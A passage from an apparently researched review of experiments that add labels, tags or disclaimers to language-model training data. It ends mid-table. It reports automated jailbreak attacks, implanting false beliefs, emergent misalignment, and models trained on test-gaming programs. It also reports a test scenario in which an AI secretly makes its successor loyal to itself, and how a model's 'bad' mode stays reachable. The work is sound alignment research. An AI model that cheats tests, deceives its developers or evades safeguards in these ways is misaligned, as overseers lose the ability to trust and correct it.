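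Fan and colleagues moved the label to the end of the document and made the model predict it. Rounded quality scores, which had not helped at the start, raised the average to 47.1 at the end, while scores with a decimal did slightly worse. So practice at predicting labels may help, and coarse labels seem to be enough. If declared intent behaves the same way, a one-word intent label could speed up learning more when the model has to predict it at the end of a text than when it reads it at the start.

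### Steering by real and invented addresses

Steering has to use labels in the prompt, and its effect depends on which label is used. Gao and colleagues put different addresses in front of test questions, this time without solved examples. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, MeCo scored 54.7% with no address, 60.9% with www.factmonster.com (a trivia site) and 53.6% with boards.4chan.org (a forum known for offensive posts). The trivia site therefore raised the score by 6.2 points and 4chan lowered it by 1.1. On an easy science test, 4chan had the larger effect, lowering the score by 2.9 points, while the trivia site raised it by 1.1.

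The address doesn't have to exist. Gao and colleagues made up addresses to suit each of the ten tests, such as www.factquizmaster.com, as CTRL's users could with news links, and did not revise them after seeing the results. MeCo's average rose from 56.7% to 57.2%, while the standard model's rose from 55.7% to 55.8%. An address that appears nowhere in the training text can affect the model only through the words in it, so a model trained on random strings could not have responded this way.

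Half a point is modest, though, and the results on individual tests don't all match the average. On TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, the address www.factcheckfun.com raised MeCo's score by 1.6 points and the standard model's by 1.9. On the easy science questions, www.sciencestudyquiz.com lowered both models' scores. The standard model may have learned to respond to addresses because ordinary web pages contain so many of them.

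Addresses can also make the output less offensive. Gao and colleagues had each model write 4,096 short texts without a prompt and used a classifier to score them for toxicity. Putting en.wikipedia.org at the start lowered both models' scores. MeCo's fell more, to a fraction of the standard model's score without an address. This is the closest these experiments come to testing values, but it is a limited test, because a model that imitates an encyclopedia will rarely insult anyone and there were no hostile prompts.

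The MeCo model could still be steered after a cooldown of 16 billion tokens without labels, which is encouraging.

Fan and colleagues compared how well different labels steer. They gave their models the openings of 50 texts on health and 50 on history, and asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to rate the continuations from 1 to 10 for coherence, correctness, reasonableness and relevance. Besides supplying a label in the ordinary way, they amplified it. The program computes the model's score for each possible next token twice, with the label and without it, and exaggerates the difference:

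score = score without label + γ × (score with label − score without label)

With γ = 1, this is the same as supplying the label. Fan and colleagues mostly used γ = 1.5. The ratings below list health first and history second.

| Label in training and prompt | No label in prompt | Label | Amplified label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web address | 8.19 / 5.70 | 8.14 / 5.80 | 8.70 / 6.73 |
| Topic and format from lists | 8.01 / 5.35 | 8.26 / 5.23 | 9.07 / 7.15 |
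| Rounded quality score | 8.20 / 5.36 | 8.20 / 5.67 | 8.69 / 6.45 |

Without amplification, labels barely changed the ratings. With amplification, all three labels helped, and topic and format helped most, even though they had not sped up learning. So a label can be too coarse to speed up learning and still be good for steering. This is the most hopeful result for intent labels in the address experiments, because a declared intent would also be a coarse, readable category that a user can easily choose.

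The comparison has weaknesses. GPT-4o judged whether the text was good, not whether it followed the label. Models trained without labels also sometimes responded well. For example, with "Quality Score: 5" amplified in front of the history texts, the standard model got 7.04 and the model trained on quality scores got 6.45.

Amplification can also make a model's output less accurate, even when it steers the model successfully. Fan and colleagues asked for a personal blog about fashion and beauty, and had the model complete a sentence about why Julius Caesar was assassinated. At γ = 1, the reason given was that his killers feared his power. At γ = 2 it was "his taste in makeup", and at γ = 4 it was that he wore too much jewelry.

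### Short prompts

In Fan and colleagues' experiments, pretraining with source addresses raised scores by 1.1 points when five solved examples came before each question, but by only 0.2 points without examples. MeCo's main scores also come from prompts with five examples. Most chatbot users don't include solved examples in their prompts, so the 1.1-point gain probably overstates the improvement they would notice.

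Higuchi and colleagues' experiments with artificial languages suggest an explanation. Each sequence starts as a single symbol, and rules replace every symbol with two or three others, five times over. Each of these five levels has two possible sets of rules, which gives the 32 grammars. A complete label has five marks, one for the rule set used at each level, but the researchers could also reveal only the first mark or the first three. They then tested the models without labels and counted how often each model could finish a sequence grammatically from the first few tokens.

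| Marks revealed in training | 5 tokens given | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| 1 | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| 3 | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| 5 | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

Revealing part of the label worked better than revealing all of it. With one mark, a model did about as well as the unlabelled model from 5 tokens and six points better from 25 tokens.

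Higuchi and colleagues argue that models trained with labels do worse on short prompts because they get less practice at inferring the hidden source. When the prompt is long enough to reveal the source, only the benefit remains, since labels make each source's style easier to learn. Results from simple classifiers that read the models' internal states support this account. In models trained with three or five labels, the classifiers identified the grammar no better than chance after five tokens, but the deficit had largely disappeared by 50 to 100 tokens.

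This also fits a result in *Beyond URLs* that otherwise looks contradictory. Fan and colleagues found that models trained with labels represented a document's topic, quality and author more clearly than the standard model did. They measured this up to 100 tokens into each document, by which point a model usually has plenty of text to infer these from.

The measured losses conflict with part of this account. A model with a worse guess about the grammar should also be worse at predicting the next token, but the loss at the fifth position was 0.8867 without labels in training and 0.8866 with complete ones. The damage appeared only when the models had to write whole sequences. Higuchi and colleagues report this discrepancy but don't explain it. A developer who watches only the loss could therefore miss the problem.

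If real text behaves like these grammars, coarse intent labels have an advantage over detailed ones because they would reveal little about the text, so the model would still practice inferring the rest. But a coarse label at the top of the document also does little to speed up learning, as the quality scores showed. A cooldown might recover some of the lost performance on short prompts, but there is little evidence for this. When Fan and colleagues tried MeCo's method, including the cooldown, the model scored 46.2% on questions without examples, half a point below standard training.

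### Larger models

The largest MeCo model had 8 billion parameters and was trained on 80 billion tokens, which is very little by current standards. In the main experiment, MeCo's lead over standard training grew from 0.3 points at 80 billion tokens to 1.5 at 144 billion, then fell to 1.0 by the end. These results are hard to extrapolate to trillions of tokens.

*MAPLE* (2026) tested models with only up to 3 billion parameters. It trained them on news articles with or without labels giving the web address, country and continent, then asked questions whose answers depend on the country, such as when the school year starts. The prompts gave the country to both kinds of model, so the comparison isolates the effect of training on labels. With 1 billion parameters, the model trained without labels shifted toward the right answer for both countries in 6.0% of 1,700 pairs, and the model trained with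 them did so in 7.8%. With 3 billion, the figures were 21.4% and 24.1%.

The labelled model's advantage over the unlabelled model grew from 1.7 to 2.8 points with model size, which the researchers emphasise. But it fell from 29% to 13% of the unlabelled model's score, because the larger model was already much better at using a country named in the prompt without labels. Increasing model size improved steering far more than adding labels did. With only two models and one random seed, it is unclear which trend would continue. If the relative advantage keeps falling, large models may follow a plain request for satire almost as well without being trained on "satire" labels.

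At least one production model, *Step 3.5 Flash*, was trained with a metadata line that includes each document's source. It has about 25 times as many parameters as the largest MeCo model and was trained on 17.2 trillion tokens, more than 200 times as much text. Its developers cite earlier research on faster learning to justify the metadata. They ran controlled experiments comparing attention layer designs but report none comparing training with and without metadata, so the model's good test results can't be credited to the metadata.

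The largest gap in this research is post-training, the later stage in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant. Gao and colleagues did not study how it interacts with address labels, and Fan and colleagues list the use of metadata in post-training as an open question. The cooldown shows that a model can keep its response to addresses through billions of tokens of ordinary text. Instruction training could erode that response more, as it did the concern for animals that Brazilek and Tidmarsh taught their model. Step 3.5 Flash has been through extensive post-training, so an otherwise identical model trained without address labels would make an excellent comparison, but a second model of that size would be expensive to train.

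## Training experiments with labels inferred from text

Researchers who want labels to improve a model's behaviour have mostly used inferred ones. Developers can't tell from a web address whether a page is abusive or leaks someone's phone number, but they can use a classifier to estimate this for every sentence in a corpus. The effects look much larger than the one-point gains from addresses, partly because these researchers choose a label that measures what they later test.

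### Good and bad sentences

Korbak and colleagues ran the best-known early experiment in 2023, using models that are tiny by today's standards (124 million parameters, each trained on 3.3 billion tokens). They trained separate models for three goals: avoiding offensive text, avoiding personal information, and writing code that follows PEP8, Python's style guide.

A program splits each document into sentences, or into lines if it is code, and another program, the reward model, scores each segment. For toxicity, the reward model is Detoxify, a classifier that estimates the probability that a comment is toxic. For the other two goals, it is a program that counts violations per character. The token "good" goes in front of each segment whose score passes a threshold, and "bad" goes in front of the rest. The language model trains on the marked text in the usual way. Afterwards, the user starts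 the prompt with "good", and the sampling program sets the probability of "bad" to zero so that the model can't switch to "bad" text partway through.

The thresholds were strict. A sentence apparently counted as bad if Detoxify estimated its probability of being toxic at more than about 1 in 1,800. For personal information and code style, a single violation was enough.

Korbak and colleagues had each model write 4,096 short texts and scored them. Average toxicity was 0.0141 with standard training and 0.0011 with conditional training, and it was still falling when training ended. But they scored the texts with the same programs that had labelled the training data, which overstates the improvement. If Detoxify, the program that scored toxicity, misses polite insults, the model can keep writing them and still get a low toxicity score.

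They also compared conditional training with four other ways of using the same scores. Two methods borrowed from reinforcement learning, which give high-scoring segments more weight, barely reduced bad text and made the models less capable. "Unlikelihood" training, which lowers the probability of bad segments, worked well on toxicity but poorly on the other two goals. Filtering, the strongest alternative, produced the cleanest code, but on code and personal information it reduced general ability more than any other method did, as measured by how far the model's output diverged from that of larger OpenAI models. Conditional training was the only method that no other method beat on both cleanliness and ability for any of the three goals.

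Conditional training's lead over filtering is less clear on other tests of ability. After further training on eight language tasks, the toxicity models averaged 71.4% with conditional training, 71.0% with filtering and 72.1% with standard training. These differences are within the noise. On HumanEval, which tests whether a model can write working code, filtering did better than conditional training.

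Korbak and colleagues found that marking individual sentences worked substantially better than marking whole documents. This favors inferred labels over declared ones, because a classifier can easily label every sentence, but an author who is willing to declare an article's purpose is unlikely to do so for each sentence.

### Attacks and late starts

Korbak and colleagues had an OpenAI model write prompts designed to provoke bad output from the models they had trained. In each of ten rounds, they gave it four prompts, chosen mostly for their success so far, and it wrote twenty more. The conditional models' average scores for toxicity and personal information stayed up to ten times lower than the standard models' scores, but kept rising through all ten rounds without levelling off.

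The conditional model's good average scores did not always extend to the worst single prompts. On toxicity, the worst prompt scored 0.96 against the standard model and only 0.16 against the conditional one. But on personal information, the worst prompt for the standard model scored 0.036, while a list of email addresses scored 0.058 against the conditional model. On code style, the worst prompts scored 0.41 against the standard model and 0.71 against the conditional one, though these scores include the prompt itself, and the conditional model's prompt may have been uglier code.

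Korbak and colleagues tested whether the marks could be added later by switching standard models to marked text halfway or nine tenths of the way through training. On personal information, the model trained with marks from the start scored 0.0013, the one switched halfway scored 0.0018, and the one switched near the end scored 0.0023. The switched models were at a disadvantage because adding two unfamiliar tokens disrupted them for roughly the first 100 million tokens after the switch, about a third of the shorter run. Still, the order is what one would expect if more training on marked text helps.

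Developers may not need to label all their training data. Google added toxicity control tokens to only a fraction of PaLM 2's pretraining data, and Korbak and colleagues cite the good results. This is encouraging for author-declared labels, since most authors would never fill one in.

### A warning tag inside the text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used a label differently, as a warning that the model learns to predict. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on web text scored from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe), using the higher of two classifiers' scores. Only in passages that counted as unsafe, they inserted a token meaning "potentially unsafe content" at random positions. The number of insertions equaled 5% of the passage's length, or about 100 in a passage of 2,000 tokens. Rates of 3% and 10% worked less well.

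The model learns to predict this token like any other, so at each point in a text it estimates how likely the warning is to come next. This estimate should be around 5% in harmful text and close to zero elsewhere.

A decoding method called SafeBeam uses that estimate. Like ordinary beam search, it keeps several candidate replies and extends each one token at a time. After each extension, it checks how probable the warning token has become, discards the half of the candidates where it is most probable, and keeps the most probable replies from the rest. The user does not type a tag. Because the method only compares candidates with each other, it discards half of them even if all are harmless, and still keeps some if all are harmful.

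Besides adding the tag, Maini and colleagues had a language model rewrite unsafe pages with explanations of what was wrong with them, turn the worst pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request, and turn those dialogues into moral lessons. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded against each version. All the models had safety training and then ordinary training on school mathematics, which tends to weaken the effects of safety training.

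| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The same, with the warning tag | about 8% |

The tag and SafeBeam together account for the last 12 points of the drop, and Maini and colleagues don't separate their effects. The rewritten documents, refusals and lessons brought a larger drop, from 38.8% to 20.0%, without any label. Training on only the safest text made the model easier to attack than training on everything, which supports the argument for keeping bad text in the corpus.

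Maini and colleagues also tried adding the tag only during fine-tuning, and about 30% of harmful requests succeeded. They conclude that the tag has to be there from pretraining. But that model seems to have had ordinary pretraining without the rewritten documents, so its result should be compared with the 38.8% for raw web text. If so, the tag lowered the success rate by about 9 points when added in fine-tuning and 12 when added in pretraining, a much smaller difference than the one between 30% and 8%.

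The mathematics training makes this experiment relevant to value adherence. Right after safety training, every model refused nearly everything. Training on mathematics problems unrelated to safety then nearly quadrupled the standard model's failure rate, while the models with safety built into pretraining got only slightly worse.

### When to begin

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, tested when to introduce the same package of rewritten text, refusals and warning tags. They added it from the start of training, after 20% of the 600 billion training tokens, after 60%, or never. Before the package was added, their 1.7-billion-parameter models trained only on safe text.

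The best starting point depended on how the model generated text. With ordinary sampling, starting at 20% or 60% usually produced the safest models, and 20% did best after mathematics training. With SafeBeam, starting immediately worked best, probably because SafeBeam depends on how accurately the model predicts the warning token, and a model trained with the token from the beginning has more examples to learn from. Simple classifiers applied to the models' internal states also distinguished safe from harmful text most easily when the token had been present throughout.

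The order changed when Sam and colleagues used a harder attack, an automated search for strings of characters that make a model comply with harmful requests. Under this attack, SafeBeam worked much better on the models that had started at 20% or 60% than on the one that had started immediately, a result that Sam and colleagues call surprising.

These results can't fully separate timing from quantity, because a model that starts at 60% also sees less than half as much safety material. Sam and colleagues reply that safety did not rise steadily with the amount. But an ideal amount of such material could also explain a peak in the middle. They seem to have pretrained only one model for each starting point, so the differences between neighbouring points deserve some caution.

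Starting early did not visibly harm ability. The model that started immediately averaged 37.2% on seven standard tests, compared with 35.6% for the model that started at 60%, and most of that gap came from one trivia quiz. With ordinary sampling, the model that started immediately was also slightly less likely to refuse harmless requests.

### 844 labels at once

A developer who marks text as good or bad has to decide what "good" means before pretraining, and has to start again if that definition changes. Castillo and colleagues wanted to avoid this by labelling almost everything. They used a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks a network's internal state into thousands of features that each tend to respond to a recognisable kind of content. They ran short pieces of the training text through Google's Gemma 3 and recorded which of 65,536 features responded. They used an OpenAI model to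 help remove features that were hard to interpret, then merged near-duplicates and dropped the most generic groups. This left 844 labels, each with a plain English description.

For each piece of training text, the 3-billion-parameter model Mancelle-3B received some of the labels that applied and some that didn't, through a separate channel that the text can't alter. To steer the finished model, a user supplies either examples of a concept or a one-sentence description, and a program translates this into a mixture of the 844 labels.

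Without an attack, this method worked about as well as prompting Qwen2.5-3B or SmolLM3-3B for the concept, two stronger models trained on more than twenty times as much text. The results differed when an adversary added text to the prompt to remove the concept. In one attack, a language model proposed up to eight such additions per concept after seeing only the replies. In another, researchers trained an attacking model for 40 steps on each concept.

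| Model and steering method | Steering kept after eight proposals | Concepts removed by the trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B, from examples | 92% | 2 of 37 |
| Mancelle-3B, from a sentence | 88% | 1 of 33 |
| Pythia-2.8B, trained to follow steering instructions | 85% | 21 of 47 |
| Pythia-2.8B, trained to follow lists of labels | 73% | 11 of 33 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompt only | 26% | |
| SmolLM3-3B, prompt only | 19% | |

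The comparison with 26% and 19% exaggerates what labels in pretraining achieve, because those two models had no special training in following steering instructions. Pythia-2.8B, an older model of similar size, got such training after pretraining and kept 85% of its steering, not far behind Mancelle-3B. It held up less well against the trained attacker, and worse still against an attacker who had full access to the model and could optimize the added input mathematically. Under that last attack it kept only 33% to 42% of its steering, while Mancelle-3B kept 81%.

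Castillo and colleagues also compared a 400-million-parameter version with a matched model that lacked the separate channel. On a scale from 0 to 2, the version with the channel had concept scores between 1.25 and 1.50 after the various attacks, while the matched model scored at most 0.83. An attacker who can write directly into a model's internal layers defeats the new design about as easily as older ones.

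None of the 3-billion-parameter baselines got the 844 labels as ordinary tags during pretraining, so it is hard to tell how much of the robustness comes from the labels and how much from the channel. This matters for intent labels because adding a line at the top of a document is much easier than adding a second network.

The method has drawbacks. Mancelle-3B scored 35.0% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 38.6% for the fine-tuned Pythia and about 57% for Qwen2.5-3B and SmolLM3-3B. Castillo and colleagues attribute the gap with Pythia to repetition, since they trained their model on the same 54 billion tokens nearly ten times. They repeated the text to save computation and storage. Labelling took 5% to 10% of their compute budget, and they estimate that labelling a corpus used only once would take about half as much computation as pretraining on it.

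No author will fill in 844 fields, and these concepts are not values. The judge in these tests checked whether a requested concept appeared in the reply, but a model can follow a concept faithfully and still give terrible advice about it.

### A token for a good character

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing values. They suspected that models learn how an AI behaves from what people write about AI, much of which describes machines that deceive and take over. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters and gave them 4,174 scenarios, each with two options. In one scenario, an AI is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own.

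On questions drawn from articles and podcasts, a standard model chose the misaligned option 45% of the time. Removing most discussion of AI from the training text lowered this to 31%. Adding synthetic documents about AIs that faced such choices and acted well lowered it to 9%, with these documents making up about 1% of the training text. The documents closely matched the questions, but the rate also fell from 40% to 6% on questions from a textbook for which Tice and colleagues had written no documents.

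In a side experiment, the researchers tested a label by adding a new token to the vocabulary and using it as the name of a virtuous character in 28,872 stories, about 346 million tokens in all. The character followed a list of moral principles and was often not the protagonist. Because the token appeared nowhere else, it had no associations with villainous robots. The researchers mixed the stories into midtraining, the last stage before a model becomes an assistant, and at test time told the model that it was this character.

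The story model chose the misaligned option less often than the standard model did, but much more often than the model trained on the dense synthetic documents. Only the story model's training text had the usual discussion of AI filtered out, so the filtering, rather than the token, could account for some or all of its modest improvement over the standard model.

The comparison with the dense documents, in which the stories did poorly, isn't a fair test of the token either. Most of a story is plot and scenery, while the synthetic documents almost entirely described how an AI behaves in situations like those in the test. Tice and colleagues suggest putting the new token into dense documents, which would show whether the name itself helps.

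This work bears on value adherence in a way that toxicity scores don't, because it tests what a character would choose to do and the effect lasted through assistant training. After every model had the same assistant training, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers, the standard model chose the misaligned option 34% of the time and the model trained with the dense documents chose it 9% of the time. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of base training worked nearly as well. Without that prompt, the finished assistant chose the misaligned option 15% of the time, compared with 13% when the documents were there throughout.

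The documents did not prevent the broad misbehaviour that can follow when developers fine-tune a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, and they lowered scores on standard tests of ability by 2 to 4 points. The results are also limited because choosing between two written options is very different from what an AI agent does with real tools.

The strongest result in these experiments came from documents without labels. They changed the model's predictions about how AIs behave in general, so the improvement doesn't depend on including a specific token in the prompt.

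### What classifiers get wrong

Some of the models that Maini and colleagues tried as classifiers rated harmless text as dangerous. Llama 3.1 scored a blog post about robotic sunglasses 4 out of 5 for danger, citing self-harm and radiation exposure. The post opens with a joke about the last days of the Earth, when "a massive glowing ball" in the sky sends radiation at anyone who goes outside. A smaller model gave a page of Christmas worksheets for kindergarten a 3 for "illegal activity".

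An author who declared "joke" would have corrected only the first error, but a better classifier can correct both, since GPT-4o-mini judged both pages safe. Mistakes this crude will matter less as labelling models improve. Maini and colleagues rejected these two models, but the pair of classifiers they chose also marked too many harmless pages as unsafe, which they accepted because they cared more about catching everything harmful. They also measured accuracy against GPT-4o-mini's scores, so "correct" here largely means that a classifier agreed with GPT-4o-mini.

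Quotation is a harder problem. Korbak and colleagues scored toxicity one sentence at a time because their classifier, Detoxify, was trained on short comments. Suppose a memoir quotes an insult and condemns it in the next sentence. The classifier scores the insult alone and marks it "bad". The mark then means "contains abuse" instead of "is abusive", and a user who asks for "good" steers the model away from describing abuse as well as from committing it. Neither Korbak and colleagues nor Maini and colleagues measured how often this happens to quotations and counter-speech. An author's label could help here, since the author knows why the insult is there, but only if the label can apply to a single passage.

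Maini and colleagues rewrote sensitive text, which has its own drawbacks. One page in their corpus showed a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, with a plain factual caption. Their program rewrote the page as a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. The published excerpt is kind and sensible, but it mentions neither Duluth nor 1920.

Some labels are poor because they rest on too broad a definition. The detector that Korbak and colleagues used for personal information also counted the names of people, places and organisations, and a single match was enough to label a sentence as bad. "Einstein moved to Berlin" would therefore get the same label as a sentence containing a leaked social security number.

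Classifiers can also be unfair to particular groups of writers. Korbak and colleagues used a version of Detoxify trained on data meant to reduce such bias, and they cite earlier findings that removing text that a classifier flags can amplify social biases. Tagging keeps this text in the training data, but if a classifier misclassifies a dialect as rude, text in that dialect is tagged "bad", and every prompt that starts with "good" steers the model away from that dialect.

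Even a classifier that made no mistakes would reflect somebody's values. Detoxify defines a toxic comment as one "somewhat likely to make you leave a discussion", which varies a good deal from person to person. The scoring instructions that Maini and colleagues wrote give points for mild medical or financial advice without a disclaimer and for brief mentions of religious belief. Their worked example, a person who thinks "we should overthrow the government because they are all corrupt", scores 4 out of 5 for illegal activity. The same sentence would get the same score if a dissident in a dictatorship wrote it. A model trained on these labels learns such judgements along with the uncontroversial ones, and a developer who disagrees has to relabel the corpus and train again.

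Authors' declarations would not remove this difficulty. An author can say that a text is meant to persuade, but few will declare their own writing toxic, so a developer who cares about toxicity still needs someone else to judge it. With the 844 labels of Castillo and colleagues, the developer can leave the choice of values to whoever steers the model, but the labels cover only concepts that Gemma 3 represents and that survived the selection.

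### Whether the bad mode remains

Korbak and colleagues began every prompt to a conditional model with "good", so their results measure how the model behaves when given that label, not how it behaves without one. Because the model also learned to predict the labels, it would presumably generate its own if the prompt had none, and would produce "bad" about as often as it appeared in the corpus.

A company that runs the model on its own servers can make "good" the default by adding it to every prompt and blocking "bad". Users can't easily undo that, but anyone with a copy of the model can. Conditional training may also make the bad mode easier to find, because it teaches the model to group bad text under one label. Korbak and colleagues report no tests in which someone typed "bad". Maini and colleagues released their model openly, so anyone who downloads it can generate text without SafeBeam.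 With Mancelle-3B, the channel that protects a steered concept from hostile prompts would presumably also protect a harmful concept from a user who objects to it.

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to confine a model's bad behaviour to a single setting. They invented a "quarantine" token and trained a 120-billion-parameter model on about 300 million tokens of documents about it. According to these documents, AIs misbehave in the quarantine setting for research purposes and behave normally everywhere else. They then fine-tuned the model on more than 18,000 pieces of dangerous financial, medical and sporting advice with the token in the prompt, and tested it without the token.

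The model that had seen the documents gave risky advice in 21% of tests, compared with 49% for a model that had seen the same prompts during fine-tuning but not the documents. On broader tests of misbehaviour, the rates were 17% and 41%. The difference suggests that the documents gave the token its meaning. Some harmless habits from the same fine-tuning data, such as answering in German, still carried over to ordinary use, as the researchers had hoped.

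But the quarantine was incomplete, because prompts that resembled the ones from fine-tuning brought back some of the misbehaviour even without the token. A developer therefore cannot fully prevent the misbehaviour by blocking the token. The benefit also did not reliably carry over to models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters. O'Brien and colleagues got less risky advice with a simpler method, inoculation prompting, in which the prompt during fine-tuning explicitly describes the assistant as giving harmful advice.

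## Experiments in which training documents state their own status

Free Wood Post could have opened its Romney story with the words "This article is satire." Such a sentence needs no metadata field, and a crawler will normally keep it with the rest of the text. It is not yet clear whether a model trained on the story would then learn that Romney never made the remark.

The experimental results seem to conflict. Models trained on false claims mostly learn to treat them as true even when the documents carry warnings, yet one sentence in the training prompt that names an unwanted behavior can keep a model from learning it. Researchers wrote all the labels, so the experiments don't test labels from authors who might lie. Most of the experiments also fine-tune an existing model, meaning they train it further on a fairly small set of new text.

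### Warnings on false claims

In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on documents that presented made-up claims and warned that the claims were false. Before training, the models' answers agreed with the claims 2.5% of the time. Afterwards they agreed 88.6% of the time, compared with 92.4% after training on documents without warnings. The warnings reduced the increase by only about 4%.

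Models believed the claims less when the documents corrected them, and belief stayed near zero when the negation was in the same sentence as the claim, as in "Romney did not say this". Models still came to believe claims that were labelled as fiction, and they also picked up bad behaviour from transcripts flagged as malicious. Models that read the same documents in a prompt, without training on them, recognised the claims as false, so they could understand the warnings even though they did not apply them after training on the documents.

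The training loss probably explains this. After "Mitt Romney told reporters", the next words are the absurd quotation, whether or not the page begins with a warning. The model could learn to expect the quotation only after a warning. But if every document with the quotation also has the warning, expecting the quotation everywhere gives the same loss, so training doesn't favour the narrower rule. A "not" inside the sentence is different because the model has to predict that word too.

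Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, had already seen something similar while studying how to implant false beliefs. For each of 24 false claims, a language model wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the claim as true. The researchers mixed these with ordinary web pages and fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.3 on the mixture. Some claims were plausible (a golfer turned down a contract in 2022) and others were absurd (gravity follows an inverse cube law). The tests included practical tasks as well as direct questions. For example, a model that had learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F might have to write the software for a smart oven.

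The researchers then put disclaimers at the top of every document. One described the text as synthetic and meant to make models believe something false, a longer one listed the false parts, and a third called the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan". The disclaimers weakened belief in the absurd claims but had little or no effect on belief in the other claims. When they asked a model directly whether such a document was trustworthy, it easily identified the disclaimer.

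A different instruction was much better at preventing belief in false claims. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations instead of documents. Each conversation began with a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to a chat model) that summarised the false claim, called it false, and told the model to pretend it was true. When tested without that prompt, the model did not believe any of the claims. The researchers suggest that it attributed what it learned to a role it was playing. The same instruction reduced belief when placed at the top of ordinary documents, but did not prevent it in every case.

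These results may not carry over to a single satirical article. False beliefs typically appeared only after 2,000 to 10,000 documents about the same claim, and the Romney story is one document in a corpus that otherwise reports on Romney normally. Models also seem to learn quite well from pretraining which famous things are fictional. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) found that an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model, when asked what was real, could tell real entities from famous inventions such as Hogwarts. Plenty of text calls Hogwarts fictional in the same sentence that mentions it, which is the form of negation that worked for Mayne and colleagues. Made-up claims that circulate widely with a disclaimer at the top of the page are more worrying.

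### Naming an unwanted trait

In October 2025, two groups published inoculation prompting, the simpler method that O'Brien and colleagues later compared with their quarantine token. The developer requests the unwanted behaviour in the training prompts and removes that request when deploying the model.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on mathematics problems whose answers were in Spanish and in capital letters. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model carried both habits over to unrelated questions. When the training examples instead began with "You always speak in Spanish" and the model was tested without that line, it almost never used Spanish but still often wrote in capitals.

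In another test, half the answers were in Spanish and half in French, and only the Spanish half got the instruction. The finished model reliably answered in French. This is close to how an author's label would work, because the instruction appeared on some documents, described them accurately, and affected what the model learned from them.

The other group, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), tried the method on more practical problems in *Inoculation Prompting*. They fine-tuned a small model on programs that cheat by giving only the expected output for one visible test. When the training prompts asked for programs that work only on the visible test, the model learned to cheat less and solved more problems correctly, although all of its training examples were cheats. The method also worked against flattery, toxic replies and a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews.

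The wording can matter a lot. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced flattery much more than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". Asking for a reply that would trigger a moderation system did not reduce toxicity, but asking for a mean and disrespectful reply did. An author who describes a nasty text politely may therefore give a model little protection, even if the description is honest.

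When Wichers and colleagues put the same instructions on good training data, where they were false, they found no significant drop in task performance, though in one of two settings the model became worse at following instructions. An author who wrongly labels a good text as a bad example might therefore do little harm, but one who passes off a bad text as good would leave the model unprotected.

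An earlier experiment comes even closer to declared intent. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also became misaligned far outside programming, for example by promoting anti-human views. The broad misalignment did not appear in a control experiment where the users in the training data asked for insecure code for teaching purposes. Tan and colleagues interpret this control as a form of inoculation.

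To reconcile such results with their own, Mayne and colleagues propose that a model still learns the behaviour it trains on, but a label can stop it from generalising to other behaviours. Some of the evidence is consistent with this. When Tan and colleagues trained a model on insecure code with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant", the prompt nearly eliminated the broad misalignment, but the model still wrote insecure code when tested without it.

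Other results don't fit as well. The Spanish experiment suppressed the habit that the prompt named, and Wichers and colleagues reduced cheating on the same kind of programming problem they had trained on. The form of the label may explain more, since an inoculation prompt is an instruction to the model, whereas a disclaimer describes a document. The "pretend" experiment supports this, because the models ignored statements that the claims were false unless the statements came with an instruction to play along. But that experiment also differed from the disclaimer experiments in format, so it isn't conclusive.

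### Explaining away

The usual explanation for inoculation is that the prompt leaves the model with less to learn. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a model would start an answer in Spanish 1% of the time. If the training answer is in Spanish, the loss on its first word is −log 0.01, or 4.6. Training raises the word's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it, so here the increase is proportional to 0.99. With "You always speak in Spanish" in the prompt, p might be 0.9. The loss is then 0.1, and the score rises by about a tenth as much as before. If the training answers are also in capital letters, the model still learns to use those, because the prompt doesn't make them more likely.

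Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, express the idea for any trait. A prompt P explains a trait away if

log p(answer | question, P) − log p(answer | question) ≈ λ × log(trait score of the answer)

where the trait score comes from a classifier and λ is the strength of the prompt. In other words, the prompt makes answers more probable to the extent that they show the trait. What remains for training to teach is whatever the prompt didn't explain. They tested this on an 8-billion-parameter model by rewriting 5% of its training prompts' answers to show traits such as formality or overconfidence. Inoculation prompts substantially reduced the traits, as did three other methods based on the same principle.

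If the explanation is right, a prompt that brings out the behaviour more strongly before training should protect better. Wichers and colleagues tested this and found correlations between the two of 0.57 to 0.90 in four cases. In a fifth, the model didn't respond to any of the prompts before training, so the measure couldn't predict which ones would work, though some did.

It also predicts that irrelevant prompts will fail. In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on malicious advice and had another model score its answers for "evil" from 0 to 100. When trained without a prompt, the model scored 91.7.

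| Prompt during training | Share of the "evil" score that remained |
|---|---|
| Random sentence | 97% |
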